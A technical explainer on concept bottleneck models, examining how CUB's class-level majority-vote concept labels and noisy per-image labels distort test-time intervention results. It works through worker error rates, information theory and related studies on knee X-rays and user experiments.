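# How class-level and noisy concept labels distort intervention tests on concept bottleneck models

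## Concept bottleneck models, the CUB bird labels and the intervention test

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are attributes that people have names for, from an input such as a photograph. It then predicts a class from those estimates alone. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "wing color: black" and "breast pattern: striped", and the class would be a species. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its current form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace the idea to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals.

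The design is attractive because a person can inspect the intermediate estimates and change them. If the estimate for "wing color: black" is wrong, a user can overwrite it and recompute the species. Researchers also use this operation as a test, overwriting the estimates with reference labels on thousands of images and measuring the accuracy of the class predictions. Researchers often treat a steep rise in accuracy as evidence of reliance, meaning that the class prediction depends on the concepts and that the concept scores depend on the visual evidence for them.

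The standard dataset for this test is CUB, a collection of bird photographs whose reference labels have defects. The usual labels are the same for every image of a species, so they may reveal the species. The original labels, which annotators recorded image by image, contain many errors. The value of an intervention result on CUB depends on how much each of these defects distorts it.

### The model and its three training schemes

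Let x be an image. The concept encoder, g, maps x to k concept scores, and the label predictor, f, maps those scores to a class, so the prediction is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The image affects f only through the k scores, hence the word "bottleneck". *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a bird whose chest is striped. The encoder fails to detect "striped chest", and f returns the wrong species. When a user switches "striped chest" to present, f runs again on the edited scores and returns the correct species.

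For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as f. Each species s gets a weighted sum of the concept scores, and the model predicts the species with the largest sum. Changing concept j from 0 to 1 therefore shifts the sum for species s relative to the sum for a rival species r by wₛⱼ − wᵣⱼ, the difference between their weights for that concept. A correction changes the prediction from r to s only if that difference is larger than r's lead.

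Each training example consists of an image xᵢ, its concept labels cᵢ and its class yᵢ. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting f and g to such data. Lʸ is the loss on the class and Lᶜ is the loss on one concept.

The independent scheme fits the two parts separately, choosing f to minimise Σᵢ Lʸ(f(cᵢ), yᵢ) and g to minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ Lᶜ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ). During training f receives the reference labels, and it receives the encoder's estimates only at test time.

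The sequential scheme fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and chooses f to minimise Σᵢ Lʸ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). Because f trains on the encoder's outputs, it can adjust to the encoder's typical mistakes.

The joint scheme fits both parts at once, by minimising

Σᵢ [ Lʸ(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Lᶜ(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ].

The constant λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors. When λ is near zero, the concept labels hardly matter and the result is an ordinary image classifier. When λ is very large, joint training approaches the sequential scheme. Because the class loss also shapes g, joint training can make a concept score depart from the concept it is named for if that helps predict the class.

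In the sequential and joint classifiers of Koh and colleagues, f takes logits as input rather than probabilities. Logits are unbounded numbers that the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ) converts into probabilities between 0 and 1.

Other versions change what passes through the bottleneck. A "hard" CBM rounds each score to 0 or 1 before f receives it, while a "soft" one passes the score on unchanged. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a high-dimensional vector and still predicts whether the concept is present (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023, *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*). Vectors and soft scores leave more room for leakage, which is information about the class beyond what the named concepts express.

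### What the CUB annotators recorded

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr, with about 60 images for most species. They chose birds because telling species apart is hard. Many sparrows, for example, look nearly alike even to expert bird watchers. The dataset's 312 binary attributes come from an online tool for identifying birds and fall into 28 groups. Most groups describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

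Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, annotated the images. To locate 15 body parts, Wah and colleagues collected clicks from five workers per image and took the median. But only one worker, who was not a birding expert, judged the attributes for each image, so a label such as "buff belly" or "white belly" can't be checked against a second worker's judgment.

The worker also rated how certain each judgment was. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes the rating as a four-point scale on which 1 means that the attribute is not observable, 2 means "guessing", 3 means "probably" and 4 means "definitely". According to Collins and colleagues, the worker gave one rating for a whole group of attributes. A worker who was sure that the wings were not blue, but unsure whether they were brown or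 buff, could not record that difference in certainty.

The dataset therefore holds, for every image and attribute, a yes or no, a certainty rating and the time the worker took. It also includes a table, listed in its README (*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* on GitHub), that gives, for each species, the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute present. For example, a species could have "wing color: black" at 70%. CBM research mostly uses neither the individual judgments nor the percentages.

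### From 312 noisy attributes to 112 class-level labels

Koh and colleagues found the per-image labels too noisy to use directly. For example, they describe a species whose belly some workers call red and others call rufous, a reddish brown. They address this noise in three steps.

They first take a majority vote within each species on each attribute. If more than 50% of the crow images are labeled "black wings", the attribute counts as present for crows, and otherwise it counts as absent.

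They then assign the result to every image of the species. Every crow image gets the label "black wings", even if the worker recorded something else for that photograph or the wings aren't visible in it. These are class-level labels, derived from the workers' per-image labels.

Last, they drop the attributes that the vote marked present in fewer than 10 of the 200 species, which leaves 112 of the 312.

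The vote treats each attribute separately, so it does not always select exactly one attribute per group. Suppose a species has 60 images, and workers called the belly red in 28 and rufous in 25. Neither colour passes 30, so the species ends up with neither. If workers often ticked both colours, the species can end up with both.

The last step limits what the model can express. *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from PyTorch Concepts, lists the attributes that remain. Only six of the 15 wing colours are kept (brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff). All 28 attribute groups remain, but the only eye colour left is black and the only tail shape is notched. No red or rufous attribute remains for any part of the body, so none of the 112 concepts can describe the cardinal, the scarlet tanager or the vermilion flycatcher, all among the 200 species, as red.

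About 80% of the remaining concept values are 0, by the count of Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. An encoder that answered "absent" every time would therefore already reach a concept accuracy of about 80%. The encoders that Koh and colleagues trained do far better than that, as their test errors on CUB show:

| Model | What f receives in training | Species error | Concept error |
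|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | class-level labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | outputs of a fixed g | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | outputs of g, while g also trains | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | no concept labels | 17.5% | 9.3% (separate linear probe) |

The concept errors in this table are measured against the species' list, not against what a worker recorded for the image. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the list is an approximation, mostly true of this dataset but with exceptions where something hides part of the bird or where sex and age change its plumage. In their other dataset, of knee X-rays, the concept labels are radiologists' readings of each image, and two knees with the same grade of arthritis can have different labels.

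### How an intervention works

A test-time intervention replaces some of the encoder's concept estimates with reference labels. Let S be the set of concepts that the researcher overwrites. The new concept vector c̃ contains the reference label cⱼ for every concept j in S and the estimate ĉⱼ for every other concept. The new prediction is ỹ = f(c̃). The image and the model's weights stay the same.

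Koh and colleagues stress that this intervention changes a value inside the model, not the bird. It shows what f would output if the score for black wings were high, but not what would follow if someone painted the wings black.

On CUB, researchers overwrite concepts in groups. Attributes whose names share a prefix, such as the six wing colours, form one group, because a person who looks at the wing would report its colour in one answer. If a species is labelled with black wings and no other wing colour, researchers set "black" to present and brown, grey, yellow, white and buff to absent in one query. Repeating this group by group gives an intervention curve, which plots class accuracy or error against the number of groups overwritten. The curve runs from no intervention to full intervention, where all 28 groups have been overwritten.

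Koh and colleagues corrected the CUB concept groups in random order. For the knee X-rays, they used validation images to work out which concepts to correct first, but they had also used the CUB validation images to retrain the models, so they had none left. Many queries about a given bird were therefore probably irrelevant to it, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups.

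The order in which concepts are overwritten has a large effect on the curve. When Shin and colleagues overwrote single concepts at random, they needed 43 of the 112 to halve the species error. When they started with the concepts whose scores were closest to 0.5, they needed 12. When they overwrote whole groups, the corresponding figures were 11 and 7 of the 28 groups. Two curves are comparable only if they use the same unit (single concepts or groups) and the same order.

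How the researcher writes in a label depends on the training scheme. In an independent model, f is trained on zeros and ones, so the label goes in directly. In a sequential or joint model, f takes logits as input, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Koh and colleagues therefore replace the concept's logit with a percentile of the encoder's logits for that concept over the training images, using the 5th percentile if the label is 0 and the 95th if it is 1.

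This rule can assign a borderline score when the researcher means to mark a concept as present. A concept that barely passes the filter is present in 10 of 200 species, or about 5% of the images. If the encoder ranks those images above all the others, the 95th percentile falls right at the border between birds with the attribute and birds without it.

Koh and colleagues call the percentiles ad hoc and suspected that they were partly why intervention helped the independent model more than the other two. To check, they trained a joint model whose f takes probabilities as input, so that they could insert the labels directly. Its species error before intervention was higher than the original joint model's (22.4% against 19.9%), but it gained more from intervention. A CUB intervention curve therefore partly measures how well the inserted values match the inputs f was trained on.

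Koh and colleagues describe two different rules for intervening on concepts that involve hidden body parts. According to the main text, they replace a concept only if it is visible in the image, using the visibility records that come with CUB, so the model's own estimate for a hidden wing would stay in place. According to the appendix, they set the corrected value of every invisible concept to 0, whatever its class-level label, so a crow whose wings are out of sight would get the entry "not black". The two rules give f different inputs, and Shin and colleagues later found that the second can raise the error by itself.

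The basic procedure is still in use. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce leakage, simulates a user by replacing predicted concepts with ground-truth labels, one group at a time, and cites Koh and colleagues as the precedent.

### Three questions behind one curve

Researchers use an intervention curve to answer three separate questions that need different evidence: whether f responds to the concept scores, whether the scores track visual evidence for the concepts, and whether a human's correction would help.

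The curve most directly shows whether f responds to edited scores. In a CBM that passes on only one score per concept, an edited score can change the predicted class only through f, so any change in the prediction means that f responded. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues trained one model on the knee X-rays with so little weight on the concept loss that its scores drifted away from the labels. Replacing those scores with true values slightly increased the model's error. Its f did respond, but it had been trained on scores that no longer meant the same thing as the labels.

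A curve can also be flat because of how the model implements the overwriting. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic robots, examines a probabilistic CBM that swaps each corrected concept for a learned vector meaning "present" or "absent". When the model's detector cannot recognise a concept, the two vectors are nearly identical, so correcting that concept has almost no effect, however much weight the label predictor puts on it.

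Whether the concept scores track visual evidence depends on the encoder g, but overwriting the scores removes g from the calculation. If every part of the bird is visible and the researcher overwrites all 112 concepts, then c̃ = c and ỹ = f(c), which uses nothing that the encoder computed from the image. In an independent model, where f is trained without g, the curve would therefore end at the same point whether the encoder detects black wings from the wings themselves, infers them from the shape of the head, or outputs noise. Earlier points on the curve do depend on g, but only through the concepts not yet overwritten.

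Saralajew and colleagues show why this gap matters for intervention. If the score for "curved beak" follows cues to the species elsewhere in the image, training fits f to treat that score as evidence of the species. A person who looks at the beak and corrects the score then replaces it with a value that means something different, so the effect on the prediction no longer reflects that person's judgment about the beak. Saralajew and colleagues test whether the scores depend on the part of the image that a person would inspect, which is the precondition for intervention, but they do not run interventions.

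Koh and colleagues offered concept accuracy as a sign that predicted concepts match the true ones, with the usual caveat that a model can score well by exploiting spurious correlations. This caveat matters especially on CUB, where every image of a species has the same concept labels.

Koh and colleagues designed the intervention test to find out whether a human's correction would help. They imagined a user who finds it easier to see a wing's colour than to name the species. Their simulation replaces that user with an oracle that supplies the class-level label. They call the results "optimistic" because people make mistakes and birds of one species do not always share the same attributes. A person looking at the photograph also does not have the species' list of attributes.

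Collins and colleagues dropped the assumption that the user is always certain. They trained CBMs and CEMs on labels without any uncertainty, then gave them uncertain corrections on sums of handwritten digits and on chest X-rays. Even low levels of simulated uncertainty cut the benefit of intervention significantly. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of that benefit, as long as the labels were not too vague. *Measuring What Matters* instead compares corrections from a perfect source, an expert and a language model. Most models improved when the concepts came from an oracle or from a discovery procedure, but some became less accurate after interventions on automatically generated concept sets.

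Bogani and colleagues tested whether CBMs help real users, in two experiments with 705 participants after exclusions. In one, 342 people sorted photographs of two CUB species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, using a CBM with six concepts. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's answer, a third also saw its concepts, and a fourth could edit those concepts. The other experiment asked people to spot fraudulent emails, a familiar task with fuzzier concepts such as "time pressure". People working alone on the emails were right 76% of the time. Seeing only the model's answer raised that to 81%, and editable concepts raised it to 83%, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not significant. Across both experiments, CBMs helped more than the other kinds of support only when people found the task difficult, could identify the concepts easily and actively used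 the controls.

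## The case for class-level labels as a legitimate clean-up

Koh and colleagues introduced class-level labels to remove errors from the workers' judgments. If all crows have black wings, thirty photographs of crows give thirty measurements of the same fact, and a majority vote averages them. On this view, setting a concept to the majority label gives the model better information than any single worker could, so the intervention curve estimates what a well-informed user would achieve.

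### Why a species list may be the right reference

Two workers can see the same colour on a bird's belly and still label it differently, one choosing red and the other rufous. Per-image labels record this disagreement over words as a difference between photographs. An encoder trained on such labels has to fit differences that the pixels don't explain, because they depend on which worker received the image. Red and rufous are not among the 112 concepts, but the near-synonyms brown and buff both remain for the wings, and there the class-level vote at least gives all images of a species the same labels.

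A field guide also describes species rather than individual photographs. Its entry for the crow lists black wings, and a reader applies that entry even to a crow half hidden behind a branch. If "wing color: black" is a property of the bird, then the class-level label is correct even for a photograph that shows only the head. A worker who marks the wings as not black has then failed to see them.

Computer-vision researchers had already treated bird identification this way. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) describes a program that identifies a bird's species through a version of twenty questions. The program asks a person about the bird's attributes, combines the answers with its own analysis of the image, and tries to use as few questions as possible. The method explicitly allows for imperfect answers. On an earlier set of 200 bird species, user input raised accuracy to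 a level the paper considers good enough for practical applications.

The comparison with a field guide is limited because guides usually show males, females and young birds separately where they differ, while the vote produces one list per species. The male red-winged blackbird is black with red shoulder patches and the female is streaked brown, but both get the same 112 labels.

### How often a vote of thirty is wrong

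Half of the CUB images are test images, which leaves about 30 training images per species. Suppose that an attribute is constant within the species and that each worker gets it wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The number of wrong labels, X, then follows a binomial distribution with 30 trials. The vote marks an attribute as present only if more than 15 workers saw it, so it misses a truly present attribute when at least 15 are wrong:

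P(X ≥ 15) = Σₘ₌₁₅³⁰ C(30, m) · 0.2ᵐ · 0.8³⁰⁻ᵐ ≈ 0.00023.

That is about one case in 4,300. When an attribute is truly absent, the vote fails only if at least 16 workers are wrong, which happens in about one case in 19,000.

The full table for CUB has 200 × 112 = 22,400 entries, about a fifth of them "present". Under these assumptions, the vote would get about two entries wrong, compared with about 4,500 errors among the same number of single-worker labels.

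The result hardly changes if the vote uses fewer images. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) used the split that Koh and colleagues provided, with 40% of the images for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. If the vote excludes the validation images, about 24 images remain per species, and the vote misses a present attribute about once in 1,000 cases.

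It depends much more on how often the workers are wrong. With 30 votes, the chances of a wrong result are:

| Error rate of each worker | Vote misses a present attribute | Vote adds an absent attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17.5% | 9.7% |

The 20% error rate is an assumption, but a plausible one for an average attribute. According to Saralajew and colleagues, class-level and per-image labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so workers would err about 18% of the time if every disagreement were a worker's mistake. Independence between workers' errors is a stronger assumption. If most workers call buff wings brown, taking the majority of thirty votes won't correct the mistake.

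The result is different for an attribute that varies within the species. Suppose 60% of the photographed individuals have it, perhaps because only males do and photographers prefer males. If the majority vote is "present", the label is wrong for the other 40%. Adding images makes the vote more likely to reflect the majority, but it doesn't correct the label for the minority.

With 30 images and a 20% error rate, the vote may not even identify the majority label. The chance that a worker reports the attribute in a randomly chosen image is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. The vote then returns "absent" about 31% of the time, which mislabels 60% of the birds. On average, the class-level label is wrong for 46% of the images, compared with 20% for the noisy worker's labels.

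So the vote improves some labels and damages others. Let m be the share of individuals that differ from the majority of their species on an attribute, and e the error rate of a single worker. If the vote correctly finds the majority, the class-level label is wrong for a share m of the images and the per-image label is wrong for a share e. Voting helps when m is smaller than e. With 20% error, it helps for every attribute on which more than 80% of a species' members agree. The case for the clean-up is therefore strong for the shape of a gull's bill and weak for the plumage of a species whose sexes look different.

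Koh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to want clean concept labels. They compare an independent bottleneck model with a standard model in a simple linear regression with k concepts and d input dimensions, where the concept labels have noise variance σ_C² and the target has noise variance σ_Y². The excess error of a model is its error above the lowest achievable. As the number of training examples grows, the excess error of the bottleneck model divided by that of the standard model is at most

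((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With k/d = 0.1 and equal noise in concepts and target, the bound is 0.55. Averaging thirty independent labels of the same fact into one reduces σ_C² to a thirtieth of its value and the bound to 0.13. These numbers do not carry over to CUB models, which are deep networks rather than linear regressions, but the formula shows why a designer of bottleneck models would try to reduce concept noise before training.

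### What the cleaned labels achieved on CUB

Koh and colleagues used class-level labels to train bottleneck models that were nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. These models passed every prediction through 112 named attributes, yet the joint model's species accuracy was only 2.4 percentage points below the ordinary network's, and the independent model's was 6.5 points below.

The concept error of about 3% is low partly because many concepts are absent, but the F1 score was also high, at 0.92. F1 combines the share of present concepts that a model finds with the share of its "present" answers that are right. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the concepts from the standard network, the F1 score was 0.77.

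They also tested whether the models could still predict the concepts when the background changed. For a dataset called TravelingBirds, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. At test time they shuffled the pairing, so the cuckoo might appear in a coffee shop. The standard network's species error was 62.7%, while the three bottleneck models had species errors between 48% and 50% and concept errors of about 7%.

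Koh and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that several species share each concept, so a concept such as black wings appears against several kinds of background during training. The advantage is evidence that training on class-level labels can make an encoder less reliant on at least one shortcut to the species, the background. It does not rule out shortcuts based on the bird itself, because the test moved the whole bird to the new background.

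Intervention improved CUB accuracy substantially, but the gain depended on the training scheme. The independent model gained most, the sequential model gained less, and the original joint model, which had the lowest error before intervention, did not improve. The order of the models reversed because only the independent model's f had trained on the kind of values that the researcher writes in during intervention.

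The workers' own labels would have been a poor source of corrections. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the species from those labels alone, and the best was right 37.5% of the time. The models of Koh and colleagues were right on 76% to 80% of the images before any corrections. A defender of the clean-up can reasonably ask what a test would measure if its corrections predicted the species less accurately than the uncorrected model did.

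Koh and colleagues called their CUB results "still optimistic" because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. The voting calculation also gives a sense of how realistic these assumptions are. Voting can come close to a flawless expert when an attribute is stable within a species, but it can't make an attribute uniform when it varies from bird to bird.

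### Intervention gains on knee X-rays

If intervention worked only because every image of a class had the same labels, it should fail on data where labels differ within a class, such as the knee X-rays. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients. Each observation has an arthritis severity grade from 0 to 3 and labels for ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

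The models predict the grade as a number, so their error is given as root mean square error (RMSE), in grades. Before intervention it was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, roughly halving the mean squared error. After all ten corrections, the independent model was again the best of the three. Only a control model, whose scores had drifted away from the labels, got worse.

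These labels were also cleaned up less than CUB's. Two radiologists read the joint-space concepts, with a procedure for settling some disagreements, but a single reader judged all the other concepts. Most of the inserted values therefore come from one reader's judgment of one image. They still helped, so intervention gains do not depend on class-level labels alone.

The X-rays are an easier case than the birds in other respects, though. The readers were experts, and doctors use these same signs to assign the grade, so f only has to approximate a known grading rule. Koh and colleagues also corrected the concepts in the order that had helped most on validation images, so the first two corrections are the two most useful.

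Some of the X-ray labels also depend on the diagnosis. The Osteoarthritis Initiative, which supplied the data, assessed eight of the ten concepts only in participants who had reached at least grade 2 on the original five-level scale in one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered 0. Those zeros reflect the absence of a diagnosis, not a radiologist's inspection of each sign, so they give f some information about the grade. The effect is surely smaller than on CUB, where the class fixes every label, but it makes the X-rays an imperfect comparison.

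Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence from labels made for individual examples in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*. They built bottleneck models for news articles and restaurant reviews and had three doctoral students label the concepts in a small set of texts that the models had misclassified. Correcting the concepts fixed many of the wrong predictions. For one review, the model had put too much weight on "customer expectations", which the review did not mention, and a single intervention changed the predicted rating from 5 to the true 4. Because the students labelled only misclassified texts, the experiment could not measure how often a correction makes a right prediction wrong.

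### Later work that kept the procedure

For their CUB experiments, Shen and colleagues took the procedure for reducing the concepts, the code and some trained models from Koh and colleagues. They describe the annotations as showing which concepts are present in the image, although the procedure gives every image of a species the same labels. They contribute a way to choose which concepts a user should check, using a sum of small decision trees that imitates f. The trees start out less accurate than the original linear f (75.9% against 79.8%) but become more accurate after corrections to three sets of at most three concepts each. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to setting corrected concepts to 0 or 1 instead of to percentiles.

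Steinmann and colleagues also kept the majority vote and the 112 concepts. They gave the model a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar images. On altered versions of the CUB test images, this raised species accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the images that the memory selected for correction, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. Class-level labels suit this method especially well because all crows share the same labels, so a correction made for one crow is correct for every other.

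*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps 112 concepts after filtering that it describes as identical to the original. It corrects randomly chosen groups, averages five repetitions, and interprets a steady rise in accuracy as proof that its models actually use accurate concepts. That conclusion requires more of the labels than a claim about how much correction helps.

The CUB loader in PyTorch Concepts, a library for building concept-based models, downloads the label files that Koh and colleagues prepared. Researchers who use the loader therefore get the voted labels without having to choose them.

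Bogani and colleagues took more care in their 2026 user study. They chose 20 sparrow images in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand, because a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast". Participants who could edit the concepts changed 33% of those the model had predicted incorrectly, according to these labels, and only 5% of those it had predicted correctly. They answered correctly in 88% of the trials in which they changed at least one concept and in 79% of the trials in which they changed none.

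Here the corrections came from people looking at the photograph, and these corrections tended to agree with the checked species labels. Participants chose when to intervene, so the comparison of trials is not randomised, and more motivated participants may have intervened more. In the email experiment, where the concepts were fuzzier, the same comparison showed no benefit, with 82% correct after an intervention and 83% without one.

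## The case that class-level labels tell the model the species

In the 2026 user study, people sorting sparrows looked at a photograph before they corrected a concept. The usual CUB simulation instead uses a program that reads the image's species from the dataset, finds that species in a table of 200 species and 112 concepts, and copies entries from its row into the concept vector. Critics argue that each correction therefore gives the model information about the species itself, so accuracy would rise whatever the concepts meant.

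The argument applies beyond birds. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses class-level labels for both CUB and Animals with Attributes 2, a set of 37,322 photographs in which all photographs of an animal class have the same 85 attribute labels.

### How much information a class-level label carries

Let X be the image, Y the species and C the vector of reference labels. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the species in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. CUB has 200 almost equally common species, so H(Y) is close to log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know C. The difference, I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is the information that C carries about the species.

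Class-level labels are a function of the species, C = φ(Y), where φ maps each species to its row of labels. Someone who knows the species can therefore read off all 112 labels, so H(C|Y) = 0. It follows that I(C;X|Y) = 0, so the labels carry no information about the image beyond its species.

If no two species have the same row of concept labels, a full row identifies the species. Then H(Y|C) = 0 and I(C;Y) = 7.64 bits, so overwriting every concept with its label gives the model all the information needed to determine the species.

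An intervention curve supplies it in steps. If C₁, …, C₂₈ are the concept groups in the order in which the researcher overwrites them, the chain rule for information gives

I(C;Y) = Σₘ I(Cₘ; Y | C₁, …, Cₘ₋₁).

The 28 terms add up to 7.64 bits, an average of about 0.27 bits per group. A group can therefore be a weak clue to the species and still contribute the average amount.

The original experiment differs slightly from this description. Koh and colleagues insert Vⱼφⱼ(Y) for concept j, where Vⱼ is 1 if the body part is visible and 0 if it is hidden (the rule is in their appendix). H(C|Y) is then above zero, because visibility differs between photographs of the same species. But the photograph affects only whether an entry is set to 0, and whether a visible wing is labeled black still depends on the species' row.

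### Are the 200 rows distinct?

Saralajew and colleagues describe the concept vectors as unique to each species. The labels are public, so anyone can check this by counting the distinct vectors. Suppose the 200 species are equally common and have D distinct vectors. No label predictor can separate species that share a vector, so accuracy after full intervention cannot exceed D/200. If ten pairs of species shared a vector, D would be 190, the ceiling would be 95%, and the labels would still carry 7.54 of the 7.64 bits. If a model reached 98% accuracy after full intervention, there would have to be at least 196 distinct vectors.

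The Hamming distance between two rows, which is the number of entries on which they differ, matters for the earlier part of the curve, where f predicts the species from a mixture of reference labels and estimates. If two species differ on a single concept, only that concept can separate them. *Interactive Classification by Asking Informative Questions* (2019) counts 21 sparrows and 25 warblers among the 200 classes, so some rows are probably close together.

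Shin and colleagues report that a single wrongly predicted concept increases the species error by 25%, which may also reflect short distances between species' rows. If f simply chose the closest row, one wrong entry could cause an error only if another species' row lay within two entries of the correct one. This evidence is indirect, because real label predictors weight some concepts more than others and images with a wrong concept may be harder in other ways.

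Saralajew and colleagues tested whether predicted concepts work as species codes. They rounded each model's concept scores to 0 or 1 and chose the species with the closest row. For a CEM, this found the right species for 70.5% of the test images, compared with about 77% for the CEM's own predictions. The rounded vectors differed from the nearest row in only 3.9 entries on average.

Researchers often try to prevent leakage with "hard" bottleneck models, which round each concept prediction to zero or one. Saralajew and colleagues point out that rounding does not remove information about the species when the labels are class-level, because a vector of zeros and ones can still identify it.

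### The lookup-table argument

The table of class-level labels also weakens concept accuracy as a check on the encoder. Saralajew and colleagues describe a model that predicts the species by any means and then looks up that species' concepts in the table. Whenever the predicted species is correct, all 112 concepts are correct too, even if the model never detected a wing or a beak.

Such a model would score well even when it got the species wrong, because similar birds share most of their attributes. Let a be its species accuracy and d the average number of concepts on which the true species differs from the one it predicted by mistake. Its concept error is

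(1 − a) · d / 112.

The independent model of Koh and colleagues had a species error of 24% and a concept error of 3.4%. A lookup model with the same species error would match that concept error if d were about 16. Its concept error would be lower if it confused more closely related species. The independent model's concept accuracy is therefore consistent with it working like a lookup table, but doesn't prove that it does.

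### Complete concepts and labels fixed by the class

The argument so far involves two properties, and only one of them is a defect.

A designer wants a complete set of concepts to determine the class, so that H(Y|C) = 0. A field guide is useful because enough details about a bird identify its species. If a bird's true attributes fit more than one species, even a model with a perfect encoder could not always identify the right one.

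The class determines the concepts, H(C|Y) = 0, only because the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels. A person would have to know the species and its list of labels to reproduce them for every photograph, including those in which the wing is hidden or the bird is atypical. The program can do it because it starts from the species.

Existing datasets have these properties in different combinations:

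| Data | Do the concepts determine the class? | Does the class determine the concepts? |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, class-level labels | Yes, if all rows differ | Yes |
| CUB-Incomplete, 22 concepts in 7 groups | Possibly not | Yes |
| CUB, per-image labels | No | No |
| Knee X-rays | Largely | No |

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* also uses CUB-Incomplete, which keeps a quarter of the concept groups and all 200 species. Removing concepts can lower the accuracy under full intervention, but the remaining labels still come from the species' row. A test on CUB-Incomplete therefore has the same artefact in a weaker form.

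### A worked example with four species

Suppose there are four species, A to D, and three concept groups. Wing colour has two concepts, while breast pattern and bill shape have one each.

| Species | Wing black | Wing brown | Breast striped | Bill hooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The photograph shows a bird of species C. The encoder gets every concept wrong and outputs 1 0 0 1. Let f choose the species with the closest row. The researcher then overwrites one group at a time with the class-level labels:

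| Groups overwritten | Vector that f receives | Species that fit the inserted labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 0 0 1 | A, B, C, D | A |
| Wing | 0 1 0 1 | C, D | D |
| Wing, breast | 0 1 1 1 | C, D | D |
| Wing, breast, bill | 0 1 1 0 | C | C |

The wing labels halve the number of candidates, which provides one bit of information. The breast label adds nothing, because both remaining species have striped breasts. The bill label provides the second bit and leaves only C, so the final prediction is correct even though the encoder was wrong about everything. Averaged over the four species, the wing group provides 1 bit and the other two groups half a bit each, for a total of 2 bits, or log₂ 4.

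Now suppose the photograph shows only the bird's head. A person could report that the bill is not hooked, which leaves A, B and C. The program still fills in the other two groups with a brown wing and a striped breast, which aren't in the picture, and the prediction is still C.

### Eight ideal answers are enough for 200 species

Eight yes/no answers have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, so eight well-chosen questions are enough to distinguish the 200 species in CUB. The dataset has 112 concepts, fourteen times as many.

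Real attributes are less efficient because most of them apply to a minority of species. A concept present in half of the species carries 1 bit, one present in a fifth carries 0.72 bits, and one that barely passes the ten-species filter carries 0.29 bits. Attributes that often occur together, such as a black back and black wings, add even less information. But researchers usually overwrite a whole group at once, and an answer that picks one of six wing colours can carry more than one bit.

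*Interpretable by Design* (2022) demonstrates this on the actual CUB attributes. Its method, information pursuit, queries one attribute at a time, choosing the one expected to be most informative given the answers so far. It can query all 312 attributes, with labels from the same majority vote. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, five answers (among them a yellow belly but no yellow throat) left four likely species. The answer about a black breast then eliminated two of them, and after nine answers the method assigned the species a probability of 99%.

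On average, the method needed 14.7 of the 312 available questions per image, less than 5%. Its species accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.8% when it used all the answers. A neural network predicted the answers from the photograph, so they contained errors that the method had to allow for. Reference labels copied from the table match the species' row exactly, so the same strategy should need fewer questions with them.

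### The same calculation with noisy labels

Per-image labels disagree with the class-level labels about 18% of the time. As a simple model of this, suppose that each label is the entry from the species' row, flipped with probability 0.18 independently of the others. A concept that is present in half of the species then carries

1 − H₂(0.18) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits,

where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. For a concept present in a fifth of the species, the information drops from 0.72 to 0.21 bits. Identifying one of 200 species now takes at least 24 balanced answers instead of eight, since 7.64/0.32 ≈ 23.9, and reliable identification takes more.

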